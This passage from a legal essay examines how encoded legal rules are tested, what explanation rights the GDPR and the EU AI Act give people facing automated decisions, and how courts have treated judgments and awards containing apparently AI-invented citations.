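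As with a conflict error in Catala, someone then has to go back to the text to find the cause. The differences can be hard to find when a rule has many inputs. The study mentions that Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to find the inputs on which several machine-written versions of EU provisions disagree.

Two teams can also share a mistake. Witt and colleagues found that legally trained people who encoded the Australian Copyright Act produced different rules unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms. Agreement makes the encodings more consistent but also hides disputes that a comparison could have revealed. The teams must also start from the statute, because a shared specification can hide errors in the same way. If two teams had worked from the Robodebt specification, both would have averaged income across fortnights, and their results would have matched exactly. A team working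 from the social security legislation would have needed the income for each fortnight and discovered that the tax records did not contain it.

Some authorities have lawyers write test cases to check the code. Mlang, a newer implementation of French income tax, passed all 476 usable cases that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. The cases are private, though, so a taxpayer cannot find out whether they include a situation like hers.

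### Grading rules against real decisions

Another method is to run the encoded rule on past cases and check whether it reproduces what happened. Jinhyung Bae did this in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (November 2026). In South Korea, small and medium enterprises receive tax, finance and procurement benefits, and listed companies state in every annual report whether they have that status. Bae encoded the rules for that status and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements, made by 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023.

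The comparison showed that an encoding can go wrong by omitting a clause outside the main text of the law. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Without this provision, the encoding agreed with 83 to 86% of the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017. With it, and with a rule that companies can have a grace period only once, agreement rose to 89 to 90%. An encoding faithful to the current text of the decree alone would have wrongly denied the status to companies that the transitional provision protected.

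The records also show whether a test was too lenient. Four language models wrote versions of the rule from different selections of the legal texts. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model, a fuller selection improved agreement with Bae's own encoding by 2.1 percentage points over a fixed list of provisions, but improved agreement with the companies' statements by only 0.6 points. Part of the apparent improvement in encoding the law was therefore closer imitation of Bae's encoding.

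Disagreement with the records does not prove that the encoding is wrong. In a sample of 60 of the remaining mismatches, Bae found that about a third pointed to rules on ownership by larger groups, which the encoding left out, and about a quarter to a grace period that had begun before the data did. The companies assess their own status, so some of their statements are probably wrong too.

The records used to test a rule must also come from people who did not use that rule. If the Australian government had tested its averaging formula against the debts it had already raised by averaging, the formula would have appeared almost perfectly accurate. The tribunal's decisions were an independent record, and they contradicted the formula.

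### Who settles a disputed reading?

Two careful readers could encode one sentence of the Korean transitional provision differently. It says that companies that keep their old status under the provision "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the ordinary three-year grace period for companies that outgrow the limits. On one reading, this exclusion applies only while the transitional status lasts, so a company that is still too large in April 2018 then gets the three-year grace period. On the other, the company never gets the grace period and loses its status immediately.

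The two readings give different results for 189 of the companies' annual statements. Of these, 130 fit the stricter reading and 59 the more generous one. The split had been close until Bae corrected errors in the software that extracted the statements. Most of the companies on the generous side had repeated their sentence from earlier years, while those on the strict side had given up a valuable status. Bae reasonably concludes that practice leans towards the strict reading. He also says that practice cannot settle the matter, because a court would decide what the provision means, and he found no ruling or official interpretation on the point. The ministry responsible for legislation issues interpretations, which officials generally follow, but these do not bind the courts.

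A programmer has less authority than the ministry but must still choose a reading, because the program has to return an answer. The choice of date on which a foundling becomes a British citizen was harmless, but the Korean choice determines whether a company has its benefits for three more years. That choice can also spread unnoticed. Bae used automatic checks to send faulty code back to the language models for repair, and one check assumed the strict reading, so it would have returned code based on the generous reading as an error.

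Some legal questions should not be left to a programmer. Bae's comparison data include German hospitals, which may perform certain operations only if they expect to reach a minimum number. Insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years, the share of sites below the threshold that were still allowed to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%. No fixed threshold could have reproduced those decisions, because they depended on judgments that changed from year to year.

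Where the text can be encoded but supports two readings, the authority can run both and refer the cases where they differ to an official with legal power to decide them. In Korea, the readings differed in fewer than 2% of cases. The official's choice binds nobody else, and a court can reverse it, but only if an affected company knows that there was a choice. A lawyer who reviewed Bae's encoding favoured the strict reading but still recommended presenting both. When a company loses its status, the notice should include the rejected reading, since the company is the party with a reason to take the question to court.

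## What explanation can a person demand of an automated decision?

In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of many automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company that lost a valuable status because of a disputed encoding could not use it, though Leo and Deanna Amato could have if they had lived in Europe.

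Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents to it, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

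Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person has to ask for it, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Neither article contains the words "right to explanation", and similar wording appears only in the preamble. Lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed, and Prajescu and Confalonieri still describe it as implicit. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the Union's highest court, has since interpreted both articles in favour of the people affected.

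### When a score is the decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 could have limited the right to very few decisions, since a person usually signs the final letter. The CJEU addressed this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, because of a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

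In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led to refusal. It was also concerned about a gap in protection, which Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the second main argument of the judgment. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it did not understand, while the agency, which did understand it, would have no obligation to the applicant.

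The same reasoning could cover a program that recommends refusing a benefit, if officials almost always follow it. But the ruling rests on evidence of how lenders behaved, and the judges did not specify how often a decision-maker must follow a score for the ruling to apply. An applicant seldom has such evidence about officials. She may have to prove that the official merely approved the program's result before she can find out how the program reached it.

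### What the company must explain

The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. But according to the information the agency later gave her, her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained its logic, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. The agency sent her nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

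The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result, as datenschutz notizen quotes the judgment. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because most people could not understand either. A complex method does not excuse an organisation from giving an explanation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

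The words "actually applied" require the explanation to describe faithfully how the decision was made. The information CK received did not match the decision against her, so a better-written letter with the same content would not have helped. The explanation is meant to let people use their right to contest the decision.

Austrian law had generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. An organisation that wants to withhold trade secrets or information about other people must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

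This is a sensible compromise for a credit agency whose competitors would like to copy its formula. A judge who has the formula can appoint an expert to check whether the explanation matches it, which CK could hardly do herself. But CK would still have to trust a comparison she had not seen. That is harder to accept when a secret method is used to decide a claim against the state, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights normally entitles a party to see everything the judge has seen.

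### A secret method in a criminal sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

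The Wisconsin judges replied that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records the program had used. They allowed courts to consider the scores if a score did not determine the sentence and the judge explained which other factors supported the sentence. They also required reports to carry written warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores are based on group data and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend, and that some studies have questioned whether the program overstates the risk for minority offenders.

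A judge who reads the warnings learns that she should be careful, but not how much to discount the score. Checking the inputs is useful, but Loomis could not find out whether an error in them would have mattered, or object that the program gave too much weight to his age. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers, yet it had refused to let the company that developed it file a brief.

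The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which makes the result easier to defend. His statement also shows that a rule against relying on the score alone may achieve little, since a judge can nearly always cite other factors.

Loomis might not have done much better under European data protection law. A human judge sentenced him, so Article 22 would probably not have applied. Criminal courts and the police also come under a separate directive, whose right of access does not include information about the logic of a decision. A European defendant in his position would have to rely on the right to a fair trial or, eventually, on the EU's AI Act.

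### Programs that belong to the state

Dutch and Italian administrative courts have demanded more openness than the CJEU, in cases about programs that public authorities used.

AERIUS is a Dutch program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature areas, and authorities used its results to decide on permits. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms before the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands. In May 2017 the court ruled that such a program can become a "black box", and that the parties are not on an equal footing in court if only the government knows what is in it. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without waiting for a request.

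This ruling does not depend on personal data, so an environmental group or a company can rely on it. Publication in advance also lets anyone who studies the assumptions of AERIUS find an error that affects every permit, whereas an individual request could have told CK only how the agency had treated her. Under such a duty, the Australian government would have had to publish the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar requirements to automated property valuations for tax.

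However, published assumptions are of limited use to people who cannot interpret them. The Italian Council of State dealt with this problem more directly. Its first important ruling, no. 2270 of April 2019, concerned a program that had assigned newly hired teachers to schools. Some teachers received posts far from home that they had not requested, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why.

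The Italian judges treated the program's rule as an ordinary administrative rule, even though it was written in code. The authority must therefore be able to disclose who wrote the rule, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it applies. It must also provide an explanation that translates the formula into the legal rule behind it. The court considered the impossibility of understanding the assignments enough to invalidate them.

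In ruling no. 8472 of December 2019, the judges added that a person must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it, and that the program must not discriminate. They also dismissed the software companies' interest in confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies a program used to exercise public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. This is a better answer to trade secrecy than the warnings in Wisconsin, because the authority can choose a different supplier or pay for the right to disclose, while the person affected has no influence on the contract.

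The most valuable part of the Italian approach is that it requires the formula to be translated into a legal rule. The GDPR entitles people to an accurate account of how an organisation used their data, but an account can be accurate even when the method it describes is unlawful. The schedule that Amato received would probably have come close to satisfying the CJEU, since it showed her income and the calculation. An Italian court would also have asked which rule of social security law the averaging formula expressed, and the department could not have named one.

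### Programs for judges and arbitrators

The EU's AI Act regulates programs by their purpose and imposes the strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Providers of such systems must, among other things, manage the systems' risks and supply instructions that enable users to interpret the output. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts.

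The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this. A human decision-maker does not change the classification, so a program that only drafts judgments is still high-risk. Under Article 6(3), however, providers can exempt a program that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or prepares for an assessment. A program that profiles people can never be exempt. The Commission's examples include:

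| What the program does for a court | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or the reasoning in it | high-risk |
| Analyses the facts and suggests relevant precedents | high-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | high-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by area of law | exempt |
| Extracts facts from claims and groups similar ones | may be exempt |
| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file to find points it missed | exempt |
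| Transcribes hearings or searches a database by keyword | not covered |

When several programs work together, the Commission assesses them as one system. A hybrid in which a language model answers questions for a rule-based program is therefore not exempt from the requirements just because each part looks harmless on its own.

The exemption for extracting facts is the most doubtful. In CATO and similar systems, the analyst's choice of which factors are present often decides the case, and a program that leaves a fact out of its summary can also decide it. The guidelines allow the exemption only if the output does not materially influence the decision, but the provider assesses this itself. The provider must register the system and document its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. The exemption gives no such right to a litigant who suspects that the program overlooked something.

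Arbitration is covered if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award normally does. The outcome need only bind one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute. Mediation, which usually ends in a voluntary agreement, is not covered. Software used by the parties' own lawyers is not covered either, but software used by a court-appointed expert can be. Under a directive amended in 2025, a body that settles consumer disputes must also tell the parties if it uses automated means in its decisions, and the parties can ask for a human review of the outcome. This applies even if the program is too simple to count as AI.

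The classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider defines, so general-purpose chatbots are hard to classify. A company that sells a tool for drafting judgments clearly has to comply. But a judge who pastes a case file into an ordinary chatbot is using a product that its provider may not have intended for courts. Under the Act, someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can count as its provider, but a single judge seems unlikely to prepare the required technical documentation.

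### The new right in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act, as published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people an express right to explanation. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects which the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

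An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. This argument is reasonable for credit scores, but less so for courts. Judges formally decide their cases themselves, so Article 22 of the GDPR will seldom apply to them, whereas Article 86 also covers decision support.

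The weakness of Article 86 is that it requires less detail. A court might answer that the judge used a drafting program and that the judgment contains the main elements of the decision. The losing party would still not know whether the program had proposed the result or whether the judge had changed anything. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, maintains that an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, an explanation of the system's "role" would have to include what the system recommended and what the judge did with the recommendation.

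It is also unclear when anyone will be able to use the right. Article 86 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although Prajescu and Confalonieri expected it to take effect in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, which now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Until then, a court or authority can argue that Article 86 does not yet cover any system because none is legally high-risk.

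If a system is already in use on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other systems have no such deadline, so a private arbitration institution could apparently keep using an unchanged program indefinitely without owing the parties an explanation under Article 86.

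The Act is also limited by its definition of AI, which excludes programs that only carry out simple calculations specified by people. It would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula. More elaborate rule-based systems can be covered, and the 2026 amendments list "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that inspection bodies may have to assess. The GDPR makes no such distinction and will often remain more useful to a benefit claimant.

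### Applying the CJEU's standard

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a credit score, but the GDPR covers every kind of automated decision. Suppose a housing office automatically refuses an allowance to the woman with 19,000 euros in savings, because the limit is 16,000. She asks for the procedure and principles actually applied. The office might have a proof tree, an argument graph or a letter written by a language model:

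| | Proof tree | Argument graph | Language model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which data the program used | yes | yes | not reliably |
| Shows the principles actually applied | yes | yes, if it includes burdens and rankings | not by itself |
| Is concise and intelligible | after shortening | after translation into prose | usually |
| Shows what different data would have changed | after a second run | after a second run | only after repeated tests |

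A proof tree comes closest to the explanation a person can demand. The complete tree may run to hundreds of lines, and would then be the kind of step-by-step description that the CJEU considered insufficient. The office should send the applicant only the part that led to the refusal: her savings, the limit, and the section of the statute that sets it. A program like the one for the British Nationality Act prints no tree for a refusal, so the office would need a system such as PROLEG that also records failed conditions. The explanation would also have to include every independent ground for the refusal.

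An argument graph would be necessary if she disputed the facts. She might reply that 5,000 euros of the money belongs to her brother, which would bring her below the limit. The program would reject this argument because the account is in her name and she has not proved that the money is his. A diagram of arguments and attacks would mean little to her, but the office could easily turn it into two sentences. Those sentences would have to state that she had the burden of proof, because that principle decided the case. If a ranking of values or witnesses had decided it, they would have to state that ranking too.

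The language model's letter might be the clearest of the three and cite the correct limit, but it would still fail on its own, because nothing shows that the model applied the limit and didn't, for example, rely on her postcode instead. The office could tell her which model it used and what instructions it gave. That would describe the procedure accurately, but it would be as uninformative as the bare formula that the CJEU rejected.

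Testing the model would give her more. If lower savings reliably led to approval and a different postcode made no difference, that might satisfy the CJEU in a case this simple, since the judges suggested explaining the effect of different data. The tests would be much less convincing where a dozen facts interact, because they would show how the model responds to particular changes but not a principle that connects them. The office would also need the exact version of the model that produced her refusal, which the supplier may have withdrawn or changed by the time she asks.

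## How far may a judge rely on machine-written reasons?

A party who suspects that a judge's reasons came from a chatbot usually has only the judgment to go on, whereas a benefit claimant can at least ask which program decided her case. A divorced father in Johannesburg was in this position in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa. He wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits on the court temporarily, refused. The judge later ordered that the children stay at their school while the father sought permission to appeal. The father challenged this second order, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the judgment behind it.

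### A case that did not exist

The High Court's table of the discrepancies has 12 entries. Several give a real case with the reference for a different one, so a reader who looked up *Tyte Security Services* would find *Masako v Masako*. Others give the right reference but a quotation from a different case. *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs, does not exist. He attributed some of the references in his judgment to the mother's advocate, but the father's lawyers accepted that she had not supplied them.

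In July 2026 all three judges who heard the appeal agreed that the children should stay. Two of them thought the order correct and saw no need to discuss AI, but Justice Ingrid Opperman discussed it in a separate judgment. She considered AI the most plausible explanation, at least for *Lubbe*, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not yet given his account, and she thought it would be improper to ask him for one in private, away from the parties.

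Her caution was sensible, because people also get references wrong. Opperman's own judgment dates the case *Incubeta Holdings* to both 2014 and 2024. A mistake like that is not evidence of AI use, but few people would invent a case and cite it five times.

Section 34 of the South African Constitution gives people the right to have a court decide their legal disputes by applying law in a fair public hearing. Opperman reasoned that a court must therefore apply law that others can find and check: "Names of non-existent cases are not law." She also wrote that a "judgment must reflect the Judge's considered view", and not the output of a process that nobody can inspect. She would have found a breach of section 34 and of the judge's oath if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. A program that cited only real cases would meet her first concern, but the father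 might still not have had a judge's considered view of his case.

According to *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, these remarks do not bind later courts because the appeal did not depend on them. But Opperman did apply existing law to the facts afresh, which gave the father what the acting judge may have denied him. She reached the same result, partly because he had caused the crisis by ceasing to pay the school fees.

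She also referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers. The judges' disciplinary body can hear complaints about acting judges too, but the easy response to a bad acting judge is not to appoint him again. As Opperman observed, that puts no finding on the record and does not protect the public if he keeps practising law.

### Should the decision stand?

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had treated similar errors far more severely in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A tribunal in Mumbai had allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. The tribunal cited six precedents, of which three did not exist and three did not contain the passages it attributed to them. The bank said that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through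 its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated all six without noticing the errors.

The Supreme Court set both rulings aside. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents affected the result only indirectly. In March the same two judges had warned that a trial court's reliance on fake judgments might be misconduct and not just a legal error, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports.

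The Indian rule is easy to apply, since nobody has to prove whether the invented cases mattered. But it can penalize the winning party for the judge's mistake. The appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause that kept the guarantee in force after a merger, so the bank may well win again on that ground. It still has to argue its application a second time, almost two years after the tribunal first granted it, although the Supreme Court asked for a new decision within about two weeks. In Johannesburg, a similar ruling would have removed the order protecting the children's school places midway through the school year, even though both parents' lawyers accepted that the errors had not made that order void. When an appeal court has all the evidence, it seems better for it to decide the case afresh, as Opperman did, because the losing party then gets a proper decision without the winner being penalized.

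Both courts could act only because the errors were visible, and the same is true of other known cases. In October 2025 an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the judge had left in a chatbot's remark that a passage was ready to copy and paste. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) mentions orders that the staff of two US federal judges drafted with AI, which misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. As language models invent fewer cases and judges learn to delete stray remarks, such visible errors will become rarer, even if judges come to rely on the models more.

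### A letter that nobody had decided to send

If a judge signs a text without thinking about it, she may not have decided anything. The Federal Court of Australia considered this issue in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved a tax official and a much simpler program.

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters but never read the resulting letter, which stated that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later waived only a very small part of the interest and sought the rest.

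Two of the three judges accepted that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the whole account. They still ruled against Pintarich, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay the tax, but not about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

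The demand for a human mind protects the litigant in *FJL v TGO*, but in *Pintarich* it protected the authority, which could disown its own letter because its official had not read it. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought allowing this would undermine basic principles of administrative law. He compared the official to someone who dictates a letter and signs it without checking what the typist wrote. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since some Australian statutes already allowed programs to make decisions.

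The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such situations would be rare. Kerr doubted this, and he was probably right, because a language model can add an unintended sentence more easily than a fixed template can. A fairer rule would let the person affected object that nobody had considered her case, but would not let the authority escape a promise by citing its own inattention.

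Judges' orders raise less of a problem. Kerr pointed out that a court's order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended, and that other procedures exist for correcting it. The lawyers in Johannesburg likewise agreed that the acting judge's order remained valid until a higher court replaced it. A judge who signs an unread draft has therefore made an order, and the losing party's complaint is that the judge made it unfairly.

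### A judge who disclosed

In August 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, volunteered that he had used AI in a First-tier Tribunal case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Taxpayers in appeals worth about £15 million had requested documents from the tax authority. McNall used AI mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with it. The guidance for judges required them to use a private version of Microsoft's Copilot, which keeps the data confidential.

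The judge also explained that the case was suitable because both sides had argued entirely in writing and he did not have to decide whether any witness was honest. He wrote that he alone had weighed the arguments.

McNall was more open than English practice required, and his reasons address the parties' arguments closely. But the decision does not include the summaries, so the parties cannot check whether the program omitted something that he also missed. They have to take his word that nothing important was left out, as they would if a clerk had summarised the file.

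McNall also cited an earlier tribunal's test, under which a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues. This test works reasonably well for text that a person wrote. But a language model can produce paragraphs that weigh both sides, concede a point to the loser and choose a middle course, even if no judge has considered the issues. A fair reading therefore establishes less as models get better at writing.

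### What the rules require

The guidance for judges consistently bars them from handing over the decision. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the conduct of federally appointed judges, forbids them to delegate it to a law clerk, a computer program or anyone else. In England and Wales, judges remain personally responsible for everything that appears in their name. India's draft regulations of 3 June 2026 are the most detailed attempt so far to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI in court, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*. The 57 draft regulations require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable.

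Making the judge solely accountable gives the losing party someone to hold responsible. It also lets the court administrators who chose the program and the company that made it avoid responsibility for defects the judge could not have noticed.

The rules differ more on whether judges have to tell the parties. Webber Wentzel compares several of them:

| Rules | Must a judge disclose the use of AI? |
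|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2023 | No |
| England and Wales, October 2025 | Generally not |
| Council of Europe, December 2025 | Parties have a right to know which elements AI assisted with, but the guidelines are not binding |
| South Africa, unpublished draft | Yes, for any material contribution, according to media reports |

The 2024 version of UNESCO's guidelines for courts is among the most demanding. In it, UNESCO asks judges to disclose that they used generative AI and to mark the passages it produced, for example with quotation marks. The Johannesburg court recommends the guidelines to its acting judges and warns them not to rely on AI for citations. If AI did cause the errors in *FJL v TGO*, the warning did not prevent them.

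Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that obliges judges to disclose their use of AI. The EU's AI Act comes close, since it requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which could include judgments. But it exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for, so a judge who signs a draft would probably be exempt.

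Without disclosure, a ban on delegation is very hard to enforce. South African courts presume that judges honour their oath unless cogent evidence shows otherwise, and the best evidence would be in the judges' confidential drafts. A duty to disclose would let an appeal court start from the judge's own account of how she used AI. A judge could still hide her use of AI, but she would then be breaking a rule as well as risking embarrassment.

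### Ten minutes with a correct draft

Suppose Ana's claim for her deposit reaches a court. A language model drafts a judgment in her favour, correctly stating that her landlord sent his list of damage on day 41, after the 30-day limit. The judge reads the draft for ten minutes, changes nothing and signs it. The landlord finds out and appeals, arguing that no judge decided his case.

One could reply that good reasons are good whatever their origin. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's argument from the practice of appeal courts supports this, as does the fact that judges rationalise too. The American law professor Adam Samaha, whose work Pasquale discusses, defends some rubber-stamping because it lets overloaded decision-makers reach acceptable results with a tolerable amount of time and effort. In Ana's case, the landlord was late however long the judge spent reading, and a slower procedure would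 have delayed her money.

This reply depends on the draft being correct, which the judge did not know when she opened it. If the landlord had also claimed that Ana agreed by text message to wait until day 45, and the draft had left this out, the draft would have read just as well and the judge would have had no reason to look for the message.

An appeal does not always correct such mistakes. Nevada planned to have a program draft rulings on unemployment benefits for officials to check, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Experts warned that if an official overlooked an error, the claimant might be unable to get it corrected, because the court that reviews these rulings may not substitute its own judgment for the official's.

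In a close case, the parties are also entitled to have the person appointed to decide it choose the outcome, even if the drafted reasons are good. For example, if the dispute were about whether "broken door" was a detailed enough entry on the list, a competent draft could support either answer.

Pasquale argues that thinking is itself a duty that decision-makers cannot delegate, except in very simple, low-stakes matters such as a red-light camera ticket. His main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The law required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he could have help finding out what the representations contained, but had to know what they were and evaluate them himself. Otherwise, as Justice Kiefel put it, he was considering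 "someone else's view of them".

If the same standard applies to judges, what Ana's judge read matters more than how long she took. If she read only the draft, she considered the program's view of the landlord's case, and he did not get a fair hearing even though the result was right. If she also read both parties' letters and the section of the statute, ten minutes could be enough for a dispute about one date. It would not be enough for a case with over 700 pages of submissions, like another that Pasquale mentions. Pasquale would require a minister to pay careful attention to the core arguments in such a case, but not to read every page.

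Pasquale also rejects the comparison between a language model and a law clerk, because a model only predicts the next word and has no experience of the world. This argument is less convincing than the one from *Tickner*, which does not depend on the program's limitations. How a program produces a draft is weak evidence of the draft's quality, and a judge may not leave the decision even to an excellent clerk.

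De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, takes a stricter position in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court's authority to bind the parties depends on reasons that a human judge has authored and can defend. Ana's judge could defend the draft, but she did not author it. De Oliveira also argues that statistical systems cannot give reasons specific to a case. The draft in Ana's case does give such a reason, though that reason may not be what produced the model's result.

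If authorship means writing the first draft, this position would also rule out many judgments drafted by clerks. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the South African lawyer Milo (2026) recalls drafting an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed to the assistance, and the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". By contrast, Milo mentions that a Quebec court reportedly set aside an award this year because the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI.

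Milo wrote his draft from the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then restructured it and made substantive changes. Ana's judge received the conclusion and the reasons together, before she had formed a view. The judge could have avoided much of the objection by reading the letters first, deciding whether the list was late, and only then asking for a draft.

The landlord can raise these objections only if he knows about the draft. Some legal scholars would therefore widen the duty to state reasons. A judge would have to name the program and its version, explain when and why she used it, identify the passages it wrote, and state how she checked them and whether it changed her mind. She would also have to explain how the program works and what its known weaknesses are. Under such a duty, Ana's judge might have to write:

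> A language model drafted this judgment from the file. I read the draft and changed nothing. I did not read the parties' letters.

Few judges would want to sign such a statement, which is a good argument for requiring one. A judge who has to describe how she checked the draft has a reason to check it. The statement would also give the landlord a specific ground of appeal, which the draft itself does not, though it would not make the hearing fair.

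The duty to explain how the program works is much harder to defend. Most judges could not write such an explanation, and the available methods only approximate what a model does. In a small claim, the explanation might be longer than the judgment, and the landlord would learn nothing from it about his case. Writing it would also take up the time the program was supposed to save, and would make the judge responsible for a company's product.

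A better arrangement would be for the judge to write a short statement and the court to keep a log of the model's version, the instructions it received, its draft and the judge's changes. Ana's judge would not have to understand the model, and an appeal court could compare the judge's statement with the log.

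## When does an arbitrator's use of AI invalidate an award?

If a judgment rests on bad machine-written reasons, a higher court can decide the case afresh, as Opperman did for the family in Johannesburg. Arbitration rarely offers this remedy, because the parties normally agree that the award will be final. They also choose who decides and can set much of the procedure. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa explained that an arbitrator exercises private power, which the parties grant by consent and can change or withdraw by a further agreement.

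A losing party can still ask a court to set the award aside, but only on narrow grounds. In Quebec, for example, it must establish one of the following:

- The arbitration agreement is invalid, or a party lacked the capacity to make it.
- Someone departed from the agreed way of appointing the arbitrator or from the applicable procedure.
- A party received no proper notice or could not present its case.
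- The award deals with a dispute that the agreement does not cover.
- The law does not allow arbitration of the dispute, or the award is contrary to public policy.

The list of grounds includes neither errors of law nor the use of AI. A party who suspects that a program wrote the award has to challenge it on one of the listed grounds.

### A late claim and five false authorities

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court did set aside an award on such a suspicion, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before.

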